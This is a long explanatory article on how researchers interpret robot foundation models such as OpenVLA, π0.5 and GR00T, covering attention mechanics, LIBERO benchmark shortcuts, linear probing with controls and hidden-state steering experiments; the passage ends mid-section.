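# Interpretability of Robot Foundation Models: Feature-Level and Attention-Level Evidence

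## What is a robot foundation model, and where inside it can one look?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Roboticists call a network that does this a policy. Robot foundation models are trained on recordings of many tasks and often of many robots. The most common design is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers build a VLA by further training a vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of images and text, to output robot actions. A newer design, the world-action model, learns to predict future video as well as actions.

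Interpretability researchers study how these policies turn an image into a movement. For example, when a robot picks up the right object, they want to know whether the network represents that object and the goal it was given, or produces the right movement in some other way. They examine the hidden states, which are the vectors the network computes on its way to an action, and the attention weights, which set how the network mixes information from different parts of its input.

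### One control step

In one simulated task, a robot arm is positioned over a table that holds a basket and six groceries. The instruction is "pick up the tomato sauce and place it in the basket". The policy receives a new camera image and the instruction, computes what the arm should do next, and repeats this until the tomato sauce is in the basket or time runs out. Each repetition is called a control step, and the whole attempt is called a rollout.

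*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the open policy of the same name, describes a simple version of the step. The camera image measures 224 by 224 pixels. Two pretrained vision encoders each turn it into 256 vectors, one for each patch in a 16-by-16 grid (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). The policy joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called the projector converts the result into the format that the language model Llama 2 uses for words. A tokenizer splits the instruction into words and pieces of words. The patches and text then form one sequence, and each position in it is a token. The can of tomato sauce might cover five or six of the 256 patch tokens.

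The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers. Attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the hidden state, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state for the token "sauce" initially represents little more than that piece of text, but a few layers later it may also include information from "tomato" and perhaps the can's location.

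Attention is the only way for information to cross from one token to another. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side, and each head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes three short vectors from every hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For token $i$, in the formula that Vaswani and colleagues published in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the head computes

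$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the sums run over the tokens that $i$ may attend to. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives token $j$. The weights of one token in one head are never negative and add up to one.

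In an example with invented numbers, a token that represents part of the upcoming action has the query (2, 1, 0, 1), so $d = 4$ and $\sqrt{d} = 2$. It can attend to three tokens, with keys (1, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0).

| Token attended to | $q \cdot k$ | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch showing the tomato sauce | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
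| Patch showing the milk | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 4) |
| The word "tomato" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |

The head returns 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 4) + 0.090 × (2, 2), which is (2.84, 1.16). Another matrix converts this vector to the length of the hidden state, and the layer adds the result to that state. An attention map is the weight column for one or more chosen tokens, drawn over the patches of the camera image. Here the map would be brightest on the can. The query is computed from the action token's hidden state, so if earlier layers have already copied information from the instruction into that state, the instruction can affect the weights.

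A model's designers choose which tokens can attend to which, and this limits what information can be found at each token. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes OpenVLA's language model as a causal decoder, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The image patches come before the instruction, so the hidden states at the patches showing a can are identical whether the instruction names the tomato sauce or the milk. Searching those hidden states for the goal would therefore be pointless. The search makes sense in π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence, because its image and prompt tokens attend to each other.

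### Where the movement comes out

OpenVLA produces a movement the way a language model produces words. The movement consists of seven numbers, which cover the change in the hand's position and orientation and the state of the gripper. For each number the designers cut the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data into 256 equal bins. If that range ran from −1 to 1, each bin would be 1/128 wide and a command of 0.30 would land in bin 166. The designers then overwrote the 256 least used tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary with the bins. The policy outputs seven of these tokens, one after another, and they make up a single movement. Everything happens in one stack of layers. (A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the bins with a small network that outputs continuous numbers, so a result for one version need not hold for the other.)

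π0.5 splits the work. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a backbone, which is a vision-language model called PaliGemma, and an action expert, a second and smaller set of weights that handles only the action tokens. Both have 18 layers, but hidden states are 2,048 numbers long in the backbone and 1,024 in the expert. The expert outputs an action chunk, a block of 50 consecutive movements, and it computes them all together, starting from random noise.

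The method is flow matching. In training, the network sees a mixture of noise $x_0$ and a demonstrated chunk $x_1$, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write as

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 ,$$

and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the chunk. At run time the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps along the directions it predicts. In every layer of every step, the action tokens attend to the images, the text, the robot's joint positions and one another. No backbone token attends to them, so information flows one way. Whatever effect the words "tomato sauce" have on the arm must pass through that attention.

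The household system that Black and colleagues built adds an earlier stage, in which the model writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". The action expert receives that text in place of the original command, so a correct movement depends on both the command and the subtask being interpreted correctly.

NVIDIA's GR00T separates the parts further. In *GR00T N1* (2025), the backbone turns each camera frame into 64 tokens. The model uses the backbone's hidden states from layer 12 because middle-layer states gave faster inference and higher success than final ones. A separate transformer then generates 16 movements in four denoising steps. Its layers alternate between self-attention among the tokens for the action and the robot's state, and cross-attention, where the queries come from those tokens and the keys and values come from the backbone. Several recent interpretability studies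 use the successor, GR00T N1.7. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that its action generator has 32 alternating layers but by default can attend to the language tokens only at every fourth layer.

World-action models vary just as much. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with VLAs. LingBot-VA generates future video frames along with its actions, while FastWAM is trained to predict video but skips that step at run time.

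### LIBERO, and scenes that give the task away

The tomato sauce comes from LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark used in most of this research. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it originally to study robots that learn tasks one after another and may forget the earlier ones. The benchmark has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control. A task counts as successful when a logical condition is met, such as the can being in the basket. VLA studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examined the specification files for these suites to see what the scene alone determines.

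| Suite | The ten tasks | What the scene reveals |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Put one of two identical black bowls on a plate | Disputed (see below) |
| LIBERO-Object | Put one named grocery in the basket | The task: each has its own scene |
| LIBERO-Goal | Open a drawer, turn on the stove, move a bowl and so on | Nothing: all ten share one scene |
| LIBERO-Long | Mostly two-part tasks in kitchens, living rooms and a study | Nearly always the task: eight of nine scenes host only one |

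The third column matters because training does not always favour policies that use the instruction. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the demonstrated action $a$, given the observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$. If every scene in the data comes with only one task, then $\ell$ is a function of $o$, and a policy that computes $p(a \mid o)$ can reach the same training loss as one that computes $p(a \mid o, \ell)$. The standard test does not reveal this shortcut, because it pairs the same scenes with the same instructions.

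When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated random sentence, π0.5 still completed the original task in 78.6% of rollouts on LIBERO-Long and 64.9% on LIBERO-Object. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't indicate which task to perform, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

A sharper test is to replace the instruction with another valid one. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that on LIBERO-Goal, every policy tested completed the newly named task in 75.8 to 98.8% of episodes and never completed the old one. These policies can therefore follow language, but on LIBERO-Object they mostly don't. LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the benchmark, asks for a different object in a familiar scene, and *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) measured a success rate of 11.0% for π0.5 there. The tasks were feasible, since a simple script that took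 the target object from the instruction and the positions from the simulator completed 90 of 100. The same paper found that LIBERO-PRO's released code had been giving policies the original instruction while scoring them on the changed task, so earlier LIBERO-PRO results with changed instructions are weak evidence of whether policies follow language.

It is less clear whether LIBERO-Spatial requires language. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* counts it as a suite where language matters somewhat, since only the instruction specifies which of the two bowls to take. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the instruction redundant there, because each task starts with a different arrangement of objects, which is enough to identify the task. Jiang and colleagues' results favour the second view, since π0.5 still succeeded in 99.0% of rollouts when they replaced the object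 nouns in the instruction with random ones. However, they left in words such as "next to", which may have been enough to identify the task.

### Decodable, attended to, used

A success rate cannot show whether a policy represents its goal, so researchers look inside the policy for two kinds of evidence. Feature-level evidence comes from the content of hidden states. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states whose strength varies with some property of the scene, task or movement. Researchers usually study features with probes, which are small models trained to predict a labelled property from hidden states, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. Attention-level evidence comes from attention weights or quantities computed directly from them, usually presented as attention maps.

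Either kind can support three claims about a piece of information, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another. The information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. The policy attends to the information's source if relevant tokens give high attention weight to the patches or words that carry it. The policy uses the information if changing it inside the network changes what the robot does.

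A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the tomato-sauce scene always appeared with the same task in training, and an experimenter now asks the robot for the milk.

- A probe on the hidden states of the action tokens names the milk correctly in 98 of 100 rollouts, so the new target is decodable.
- In one head the action tokens put 60% of their weight on the milk carton. The policy attends to it.
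- The arm goes to the tomato sauce anyway. The experimenter overwrites whatever the hidden states hold about milk with the equivalent for butter, and the path of the arm stays the same. The policy does not use the instructed target.
- Finally the experimenter takes the patches around the groceries, which get 2% of the weight, and overwrites their hidden states with those from the orange-juice scene. The arm now reaches for the spot where the orange juice would have stood. What the policy uses is the layout, to which it barely attends.

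Among the three claims, the only safe inference is that information the policy uses must be somewhere in the network, although perhaps in a form that a linear probe misses. The network can also contain information that the policy doesn't use, and attention alone doesn't show whether information is present or used. Jiang and colleagues use the term "representation-to-control grounding gap" for the real-life version of the milk case, where the policy encodes a target that does not control the arm.

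### Tools made for language models

Nearly all the tools for interpreting robot foundation models come from research on language models. Although VLAs contain language models, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that insights from that research do not transfer trivially, partly because VLAs have several kinds of input and output and often combine a transformer with a diffusion model.

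*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that the standard toolkit relies on convenient properties that text-generating transformers happen to have. It turns seven of these properties into cautions, labelled A1 to A7. They include a single residual stream, a single unembedding matrix, homogeneous layers, one forward pass per output and a verifiable target token. The guide also sorts VLAs into seven architecture types and finds that a VLA lacks between two and six of the properties, depending on its design.

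π0.5's backbone and action expert have residual streams of different widths, so a direction found in the backbone has the wrong number of dimensions for the action expert. In a language model, the unembedding matrix turns the last hidden state into scores for words. Researchers also apply it at middle layers to read off a provisional answer, a method called the "logit lens". An action expert outputs motor commands instead of words, so Jiang and colleagues use an "action lens", which applies the policy's action readout to middle layers. They treat its output as a diagnostic, not as a calibrated prediction of what the robot will do.

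GR00T's action generator can attend to language only at certain layers, and this alone can make a plot of language influence by layer rise and fall. Wulff and Cangelosi found a periodic pattern that matches the placement of the cross-attention layers, but they regard the architectural explanation as a hypothesis, since GR00T and π0.5 differ in other ways too. Because denoising takes repeated forward passes, an action token in π0.5 has ten hidden states per layer in each control step, and the researcher has to choose among them or combine them.

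The missing target token may be the most serious loss. A language model's answer is right or wrong at a particular word, but a robot arm can take many different paths to put a can in a basket, and a slight change in its movement may have no effect or may cause a failure twenty steps later. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) names this as one of two obstacles. The other is that features in a robot policy are hard to label without words. To learn whether an internal change matters, researchers have to run the robot or simulator many times.

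A tool can return reasonable-looking numbers even when its assumptions fail, as Wulff and Cangelosi found with attribution patching. This method approximates activation patching, which runs a policy on a corrupted instruction, restores the hidden state from the clean run at one layer, and measures how the error in the predicted action changes. Activation patching needs a separate run for each layer tested. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all layers at once by multiplying the difference between clean and corrupted hidden states by the gradient of the error. The estimates closely followed the real effects on GR00T N1.7 but not on π0.5, even though the procedure and benchmark were the same. The mismatch was visible only by comparison with the slower activation patching results.

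## Can objects and goals be read from a policy's hidden states?

Researchers were probing simulated robots before robot foundation models existed. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, 2022) trained agents to find a named object in a room or to travel to given coordinates. Each agent's memory was a recurrent layer of 512 units. The researchers' system, iSEE, used the activity of those units to predict facts such as whether the target was visible, whether the floor ahead was free and how far the agent was from its starting point. Capable agents make too few mistakes to give varied data, so the researchers forced every agent along the same 101 routes, which a person had recorded with deliberate collisions and detours.

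In the better of the two object-finding agents, iSEE predicted whether the spot straight ahead was reachable with an AUROC of 0.75. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) iSEE did worse on networks of the same design with random weights in the memory layer, which suggests that training had added the information. For the coordinate-seeking agents, however, iSEE could predict the distance to the target even from untrained networks, because a sensor feeds that distance into the network at every step. When Dwivedi and colleagues replaced the sensor's output with noise, the prediction failed. iSEE also predicted the distance from the start, a rough measure of progress, from the trained agents' units, but the researchers suspect that it was partly reusing the target distance.

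They then froze some units at their average activity. Freezing the ten units most useful for predicting target visibility made the object-finding agent's routes much less efficient, while freezing 50 random units had little effect. Freezing the units that predicted reachability did less harm to efficiency and raised the success rate.

iSEE makes its predictions with gradient-boosted decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns. Most VLA studies use linear probes instead, because a simpler probe has less capacity to work out the answer by itself.

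### Building a linear probe

A linear probe is a regression, and building one takes four steps.

1. Choose a layer and one or more tokens. Many studies average the hidden states over all tokens (mean-pooling), which gives one vector per frame but loses track of where in the image the information was.
2. Label every frame. In simulation the labels are cheap, since the simulator knows where the can is and whether the gripper holds it.
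3. Fit the probe while the policy's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test it on episodes that played no part in the fitting. Neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would let the probe score well by matching near-duplicates.

For a yes-or-no property such as "the gripper holds the can", the usual choice is logistic regression. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability

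$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy $-\sum_n [\,y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\,]$, where $y_n$ is 1 if the property holds in frame $n$ and 0 if not. For a number such as the can's height, ridge regression minimises

$$\sum_n (y_n - w \cdot h_n - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit the noise in a few thousand frames. Researchers usually report the result as

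$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_n$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In a typical application, *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) fits a ridge probe at each layer to predict the demonstrated action from the average over all tokens. The best layer of the policy it proposes reaches 0.60.

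In this small invented example, each hidden state has only two numbers and $\lambda = 1$. The label is the can's height in centimetres. The last two columns show a control, in which the experimenter shuffles the heights among the frames and fits a new probe.

| Frame | Hidden state | Height | Prediction | Shuffled height | Control prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (1, 1) | 12 | | 2 | |
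| Training 2 | (1, −1) | 10 | | 12 | |
| Training 3 | (−1, 1) | 2 | | 10 | |
| Training 4 | (−1, −1) | 0 | | 0 | |
| Held out 1 | (1.5, 0) | 13 | 12.0 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Held out 2 | (0.5, 1) | 8 | 8.8 | 13 | 6.4 |
| Held out 3 | (−0.5, −1) | 3 | 3.2 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Held out 4 | (−1.5, 0) | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 4.8 |

The regression on the real labels gives $6 + 4h_1 + 0.8h_2$. Its squared errors on the held-out frames sum to 1.68, compared with 98 for always predicting the average, so $R^2$ is 0.98. The regression on the shuffled labels gives $6 + 0.8h_1$, with an $R^2$ of −0.05, so the score on the real labels does not come from the probe's ability to fit any labels.

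The idea of such a control comes from Hewitt and Liang's (2019) work on language models, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Hidden states should not encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. They defined "selectivity" as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. In ELMo, an older language model, probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second but much less selective, so accuracy alone could have suggested the wrong layer as the better representation of parts of speech. On the same task, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy.

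Two papers question selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best possible model for such a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the control a poor match for real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on a control task and so would have counted as the least selective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

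A more serious problem for robots is that a probe can score well by using elapsed time. Suppose the first number in the invented hidden states only tracks how much of the episode has passed, and every demonstration lifts the can at about the same moment. The probe would still score 0.98 and the shuffled control would still fail, but the policy might represent nothing about the can. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to time along with every other link, so the control can't distinguish a policy that represents the can from one that represents only elapsed time.

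*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a language-model study, has a better control for this. It probes hidden states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where later positions have systematically different labels. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. The robot equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among frames from the same moment of different episodes.

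### Objects, relations and the scene

In the first large probing study of a VLA, *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the truth of statements about a scene could be read from OpenVLA's hidden states. They collected five successful episodes of each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which OpenVLA puts one of two black bowls on a plate. Detector functions marked 224 statements about objects, such as "bowl 1 is on the plate", and 12 about actions, such as "the gripper holds bowl 1" or "the arm should move towards the plate", as true or false in every frame. The researchers then fitted 66 logistic probes, one for the object statements and one for the action statements at each of OpenVLA's 33 layers (the initial embeddings and 32 transformer blocks). They assigned whole episodes to either training or testing.

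Lu and colleagues removed labels that almost never changed, which left nine kinds of statement. Seven concerned objects (behind, in front of, left of, right of, inside, on and open) and two concerned actions (grasped and should move towards). Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both object and action statements. It was much lower only at layer 0, the initial embeddings, where it dropped for all nine kinds. The researchers had expected object relations to be clearest in early layers and action states in later ones, but found no such pattern.

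An accuracy of 0.90 can mean very little here because the researchers kept any label that was true in between 1% and 99% of frames and did not balance the classes. If a bowl is in the drawer in 5% of frames, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. The weak results at layer 0 are somewhat reassuring. A probe could have made the same constant predictions there, so later layers must have added something.

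The hidden states may still have added only information about which task was running. Only the two bowls change place between the ten tasks, and the plate is always the destination. Episodes of the same task could fall on both sides of the split, so a probe that identified the task could predict most of the relations from other episodes of that task. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of variety made classification much easier and may have hidden the difference between layers they were looking for. They did not run a shuffled-label control, but one would not have ruled out this explanation.

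In a simulator, researchers can break the link between object and scene directly. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) moved the arm and the target object independently, so that neither position predicted the other. Within a scene, the arm's position was decodable from the first layer. The target's position became decodable at the instruction tokens and the final tokens only between layers 12 and 21, and in the action expert only from layer 18. This is much better evidence that a policy represents an object. The instruction text does not contain the object's coordinates, so attention must have brought them to those tokens from the image. The late onset is also informative, because a probe that worked out the position from raw image information should have succeeded in earlier layers.

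The goal's identity is easier to decode than its position, but the result is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues decoded the instructed target from instruction tokens almost perfectly, even in policies that often took the wrong object, but those tokens already contain the target's name. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found task-relevant information linearly decodable in every architecture it covers, with goals in the vision-language pathway and the changing physical state in the action pathway. One would also expect such near-universal success if much of the information were already in the input.

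### What happens next, and how much is left

Since the current scene is in the camera image, some researchers have looked for information about the future instead. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, defined a state transition as

$$\Delta e_{t \to t+K} = e_{t+K} - e_t ,$$

where $e_t$ is the average of the image embeddings at step $t$, before the language model processes them. They trained probes to predict this difference from hidden states at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, for horizons $K$ of 1 to 30 steps. They subtracted the present embedding because consecutive frames look so alike that predicting $e_{t+1}$ itself would be trivial. The data came from 400 LIBERO episodes. The table gives $R^2$ on the test data for the best probe in each case.

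| Suite | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Molinari and colleagues tested whether the probes were learning the task themselves rather than reading information from the hidden states. For each of the 123 probes with a positive $R^2$, they shuffled the labels 100 times, and the real labels gave better results in every case ($p < 0.01$). They also trained probes on the embeddings $e_t$ alone, and the hidden states gave better predictions in every suite and at every horizon. This comparison slightly favours the hidden states, because it sets the best of many hidden-state probes against the best of two embedding probes, and in 12 of the 16 cases in the table the best hidden-state probe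 also received the embeddings. The advantage was less consistent in an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, which suggests that further training on robot data helped.

The study establishes that OpenVLA's layers make upcoming changes easier to read off linearly than its input embeddings do. The results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that OpenVLA has an "internal world model" that predicts the results of its actions. The researchers describe their averages as taken over image patches, which in OpenVLA cannot attend to the instruction, so the averages would contain neither the instruction nor the action that the policy is about to choose. A probe could still predict the next 30 steps from the picture, because in most of LIBERO the picture shows what the task is and the robot's pose shows how far it has got. The good result on LIBERO-Object fits this explanation. The result on LIBERO-Long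 fits it less well, but the tasks there are also longer and more varied.

The role of time is even plainer in work on task progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define progress at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps as

$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark, with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations of each. A linear probe on the mean-pooled hidden states at the first layer of the language model reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 on held-out episodes. The policy has no clock and receives only the current images, joint positions and instruction, so the probe must have inferred the time from whatever changes during an episode, such as the pose of the arm.

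Bhardwaj and colleagues ran more controls than anyone else in this group. They trained neural-network probes with up to 1,024 hidden units on real and on shuffled labels, and the gap between the two stayed large at every size. For one task, they also fitted a linear probe to the raw observations. On episodes from outside the training distribution, $R^2$ was 0.81 for π0.5's hidden states and −2,628 for the raw observations. The second figure is so low because the regression extrapolated to predictions far outside the range from 0 to 1, and it does not show that the images lack the information. In fact, probes could already decode progress from π0.5's backbone, PaliGemma, before any training on robot data, although they did much better on the robot-trained versions.

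In their most revealing test, the researchers took frames in which the robot puts a pear on a plate and changed the instruction to move the apple instead. A probe that tracked progress on the instructed task should then have indicated almost no progress, but the first-layer probe's output hardly changed. Its $R^2$ of 0.95 therefore came from tracking how far the visible movement had gone, regardless of the instruction.

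The researchers then trained a new probe at layer 10 on pairs of hidden states, one with the original instruction and one with a swapped noun, and labelled every swapped example as "no progress". The new probe responded to the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33. This shows that by layer 10 the hidden states contain information about whether the words match the scene and movement. Such probes found no sign of this in the first five layers. The result is weaker evidence that the hidden states represent progress, because a probe trained on these labels could mostly be detecting the mismatch. When the researchers swapped the fruit in the instruction and let the policy run, the arm still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes.

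Probes trained on some tasks also transferred unevenly to others. The best single training task gave an $R^2$ of about 0.39 on the remaining nine, and the best choice of eight gave 0.85, but the average over all choices of training tasks levelled off at around 0.37. Such a probe can still be useful for detecting stalled rollouts, because this only requires its output to stop falling when the robot gets stuck.

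Finally, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to make the policy behave as if it were further along. To change a linear probe's reading by an amount $\delta$, one adds a multiple of its weight vector to the hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{\delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w \cdot \tilde h + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \delta .$$

The edit necessarily changes the probe's reading at the layer where it is made. When the researchers shifted the first layer's hidden states by 0.2 along the direction that predicts progress well, the readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the actions did not come to resemble those from later in the demonstration. They tried only one direction, one layer and one strength, so other edits might work.

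### What an action would do

A robot choosing a movement has to account for where an object such as a mug will end up, which depends on the movement. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that the usual probe, which they call static, is unsuited to predicting this. It uses one fixed direction for each quantity, so its prediction is the same whatever the robot does next. They replace it with a probe whose direction depends on the action.

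Their toy example is a cart with sideways position $p_y$ and heading $\theta$, which drives at speed $v$ and turns at rate $\omega$. For the dynamics they chose, its sideways position at the end of a movement is exactly

$$p_y + \theta\, S^{1} + S^{21}, \qquad S^{1} = \int v\,dt, \qquad S^{21} = \iint_{t_1 \le t_2} \omega(t_1)\, v(t_2)\, dt_1\, dt_2 .$$

$S^1$ is the distance driven, and $S^{21}$ measures how much driving follows the turning. Suppose the cart starts at $p_y = 0$ with heading 0.1 and drives at speed 1 for one second. Without turning, it ends 0.1 to the side. If it also turns steadily at a rate of 0.2, $S^{21}$ is 0.1 and the cart ends 0.2 to the side. The formula is a dot product between $(p_y, \theta, 1)$, which depends only on the state, and $(1, S^1, S^{21})$, which depends only on the action. Integrals like these make up the "signature" of a path.

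Jeong and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth systems over short enough horizons, any finite set of physical quantities can be approximated to any desired accuracy by such dot products with some vector describing the state. The proof does not establish that training produces such a vector, so they tested this empirically on OpenVLA-OFT.

The task was to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. The researchers ran the policy from 50 starting layouts and saved 788 states. At 404 of these they reset the simulator 32 times and executed a different chunk of eight movements each time, namely the policy's own chunk and 31 smooth variations. The hidden states came from the last layer at the 56 action tokens, compressed to their main components. From the compressed vector $z$ and the signature $S$ of the chunk, the action-conditioned probe predicts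 the change in a quantity as

$$\Delta \hat\psi = z^{\top} M S ,$$

where $M$ is a learned matrix. This form allows the same movement to have different effects in different states. Raising the arm by five centimetres raises the mug by five centimetres if the gripper holds it and by nothing if it doesn't. A simpler additive probe, $a \cdot z + c \cdot S$, cannot express that.

The table gives $R^2$ on held-out episodes. The second results column uses the static probe's estimate of the current position as the forecast, which amounts to assuming that nothing moves. The third adds a change predicted from the hidden state alone, and the last adds the action-conditioned change.

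| Quantity | Now, static | After chunk, static | After chunk, plus change from state alone | After chunk, plus action-conditioned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, height | 0.956 | 0.636 | 0.918 | 0.946 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.965 | 0.620 | 0.921 | 0.959 |
| White mug, horizontal x | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.753 | 0.767 |
| White mug, horizontal y | 0.865 | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
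| Yellow-and-white mug, horizontal x | 0.580 | 0.453 | 0.565 | 0.593 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, horizontal y | 0.814 | 0.752 | 0.842 | 0.846 |

The paper emphasises the contrast for the two mug heights, where the static probe scores 0.64 and 0.62 and the action-conditioned probe scores 0.95 and 0.96. Most of that gain does not require knowing which chunk the robot executed, since an ordinary linear probe that predicts the change from the hidden state alone already scores 0.92 for both. Jeong and colleagues explain that this is because the policy's own chunk is a function of the hidden state and the other 31 chunks are variations on that chunk. The static probe does badly mainly because the researchers fitted it to present heights but used it to predict future ones.

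The action does matter for the finer differences between chunks. For the change in height alone, $R^2$ for the two mugs rises from 0.83 and 0.81 with only the hidden state to 0.88 and 0.86 with the additive probe, and to 0.92 for both with the action-conditioned probe. Neural-network probes improved on this by at most about 0.03, so the relation is close to linear in the hidden state. But the probe receives the chunk as an input and learns $M$ from simulated outcomes, so the probe itself may have learned part of how a movement affects a mug. The study has no shuffled-label control or comparison with image embeddings, either of which would have helped settle this, and it covers one task in one policy.

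In the steering test, Jeong and colleagues checked whether these directions can also change what the robot does. They kept the physical state fixed, shifted the last hidden states along a chosen direction, reran the action head (the small network that outputs OpenVLA-OFT's movements) and simulated the resulting chunk. They did this at 20 held-out states for each of seven quantities, choosing states where the candidate chunks had made the most difference. The table shows the median effect, in millimetres, of going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive shift for three of the quantities.

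| Direction | White mug, height | Yellow-and-white mug, height | White mug, closeness to its plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static probe | −2.2 | −2.1 | −11.3 |
| Action-conditioned probe, ignoring the head | +2.1 | +5.5 | +7.6 |
| Action-conditioned probe, combined with the head | +12.9 | +11.2 | +11.9 |
| Best local direction, found with the simulator | +12.9 | +11.6 | +12.3 |
| Random | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

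The researchers used the chain rule to combine the probe with the head. They measured how a small shift in the hidden state changes the chunk, and used the probe to estimate how that change affects the mug. Shifting the hidden state along the resulting direction raised the quantity steadily at 138 of 140 states. They then applied the direction at each of six successive chunks. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 20 cm from the white mug with a negative shift, 11.8 cm with no shift and 9 cm with a positive shift. The robot still went for the white mug first in every case, including when they steered it towards the other mug.

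This result confirms that the probe accurately predicts the effects of small changes in movement. It is not evidence that the policy plans with an internal estimate of mug height, because the shift comes after all the policy's attention layers and acts directly on the head. Any direction that makes the head output a more upward movement will raise a mug in the gripper. The result leaves open whether the policy itself predicts these effects.

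The static direction bears more directly on whether the policy uses the information that can be decoded from its hidden states. It predicts the mugs' current height with an $R^2$ of about 0.96, yet pushing the hidden state along it lowered them. Jeong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the policy might be compensating, because a mug that is already high needs less lifting. If they are right, the policy does use the height, and the steering seemed to fail because the researchers expected the opposite response.

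### Controls that are still missing

A probe can score well for at least three reasons other than the policy having built a representation of the object or goal. The probe may have enough capacity to fit anything, the label may be predictable from the scene or the time step, or the answer may already be in the input. The five main studies addressed these possibilities unevenly.

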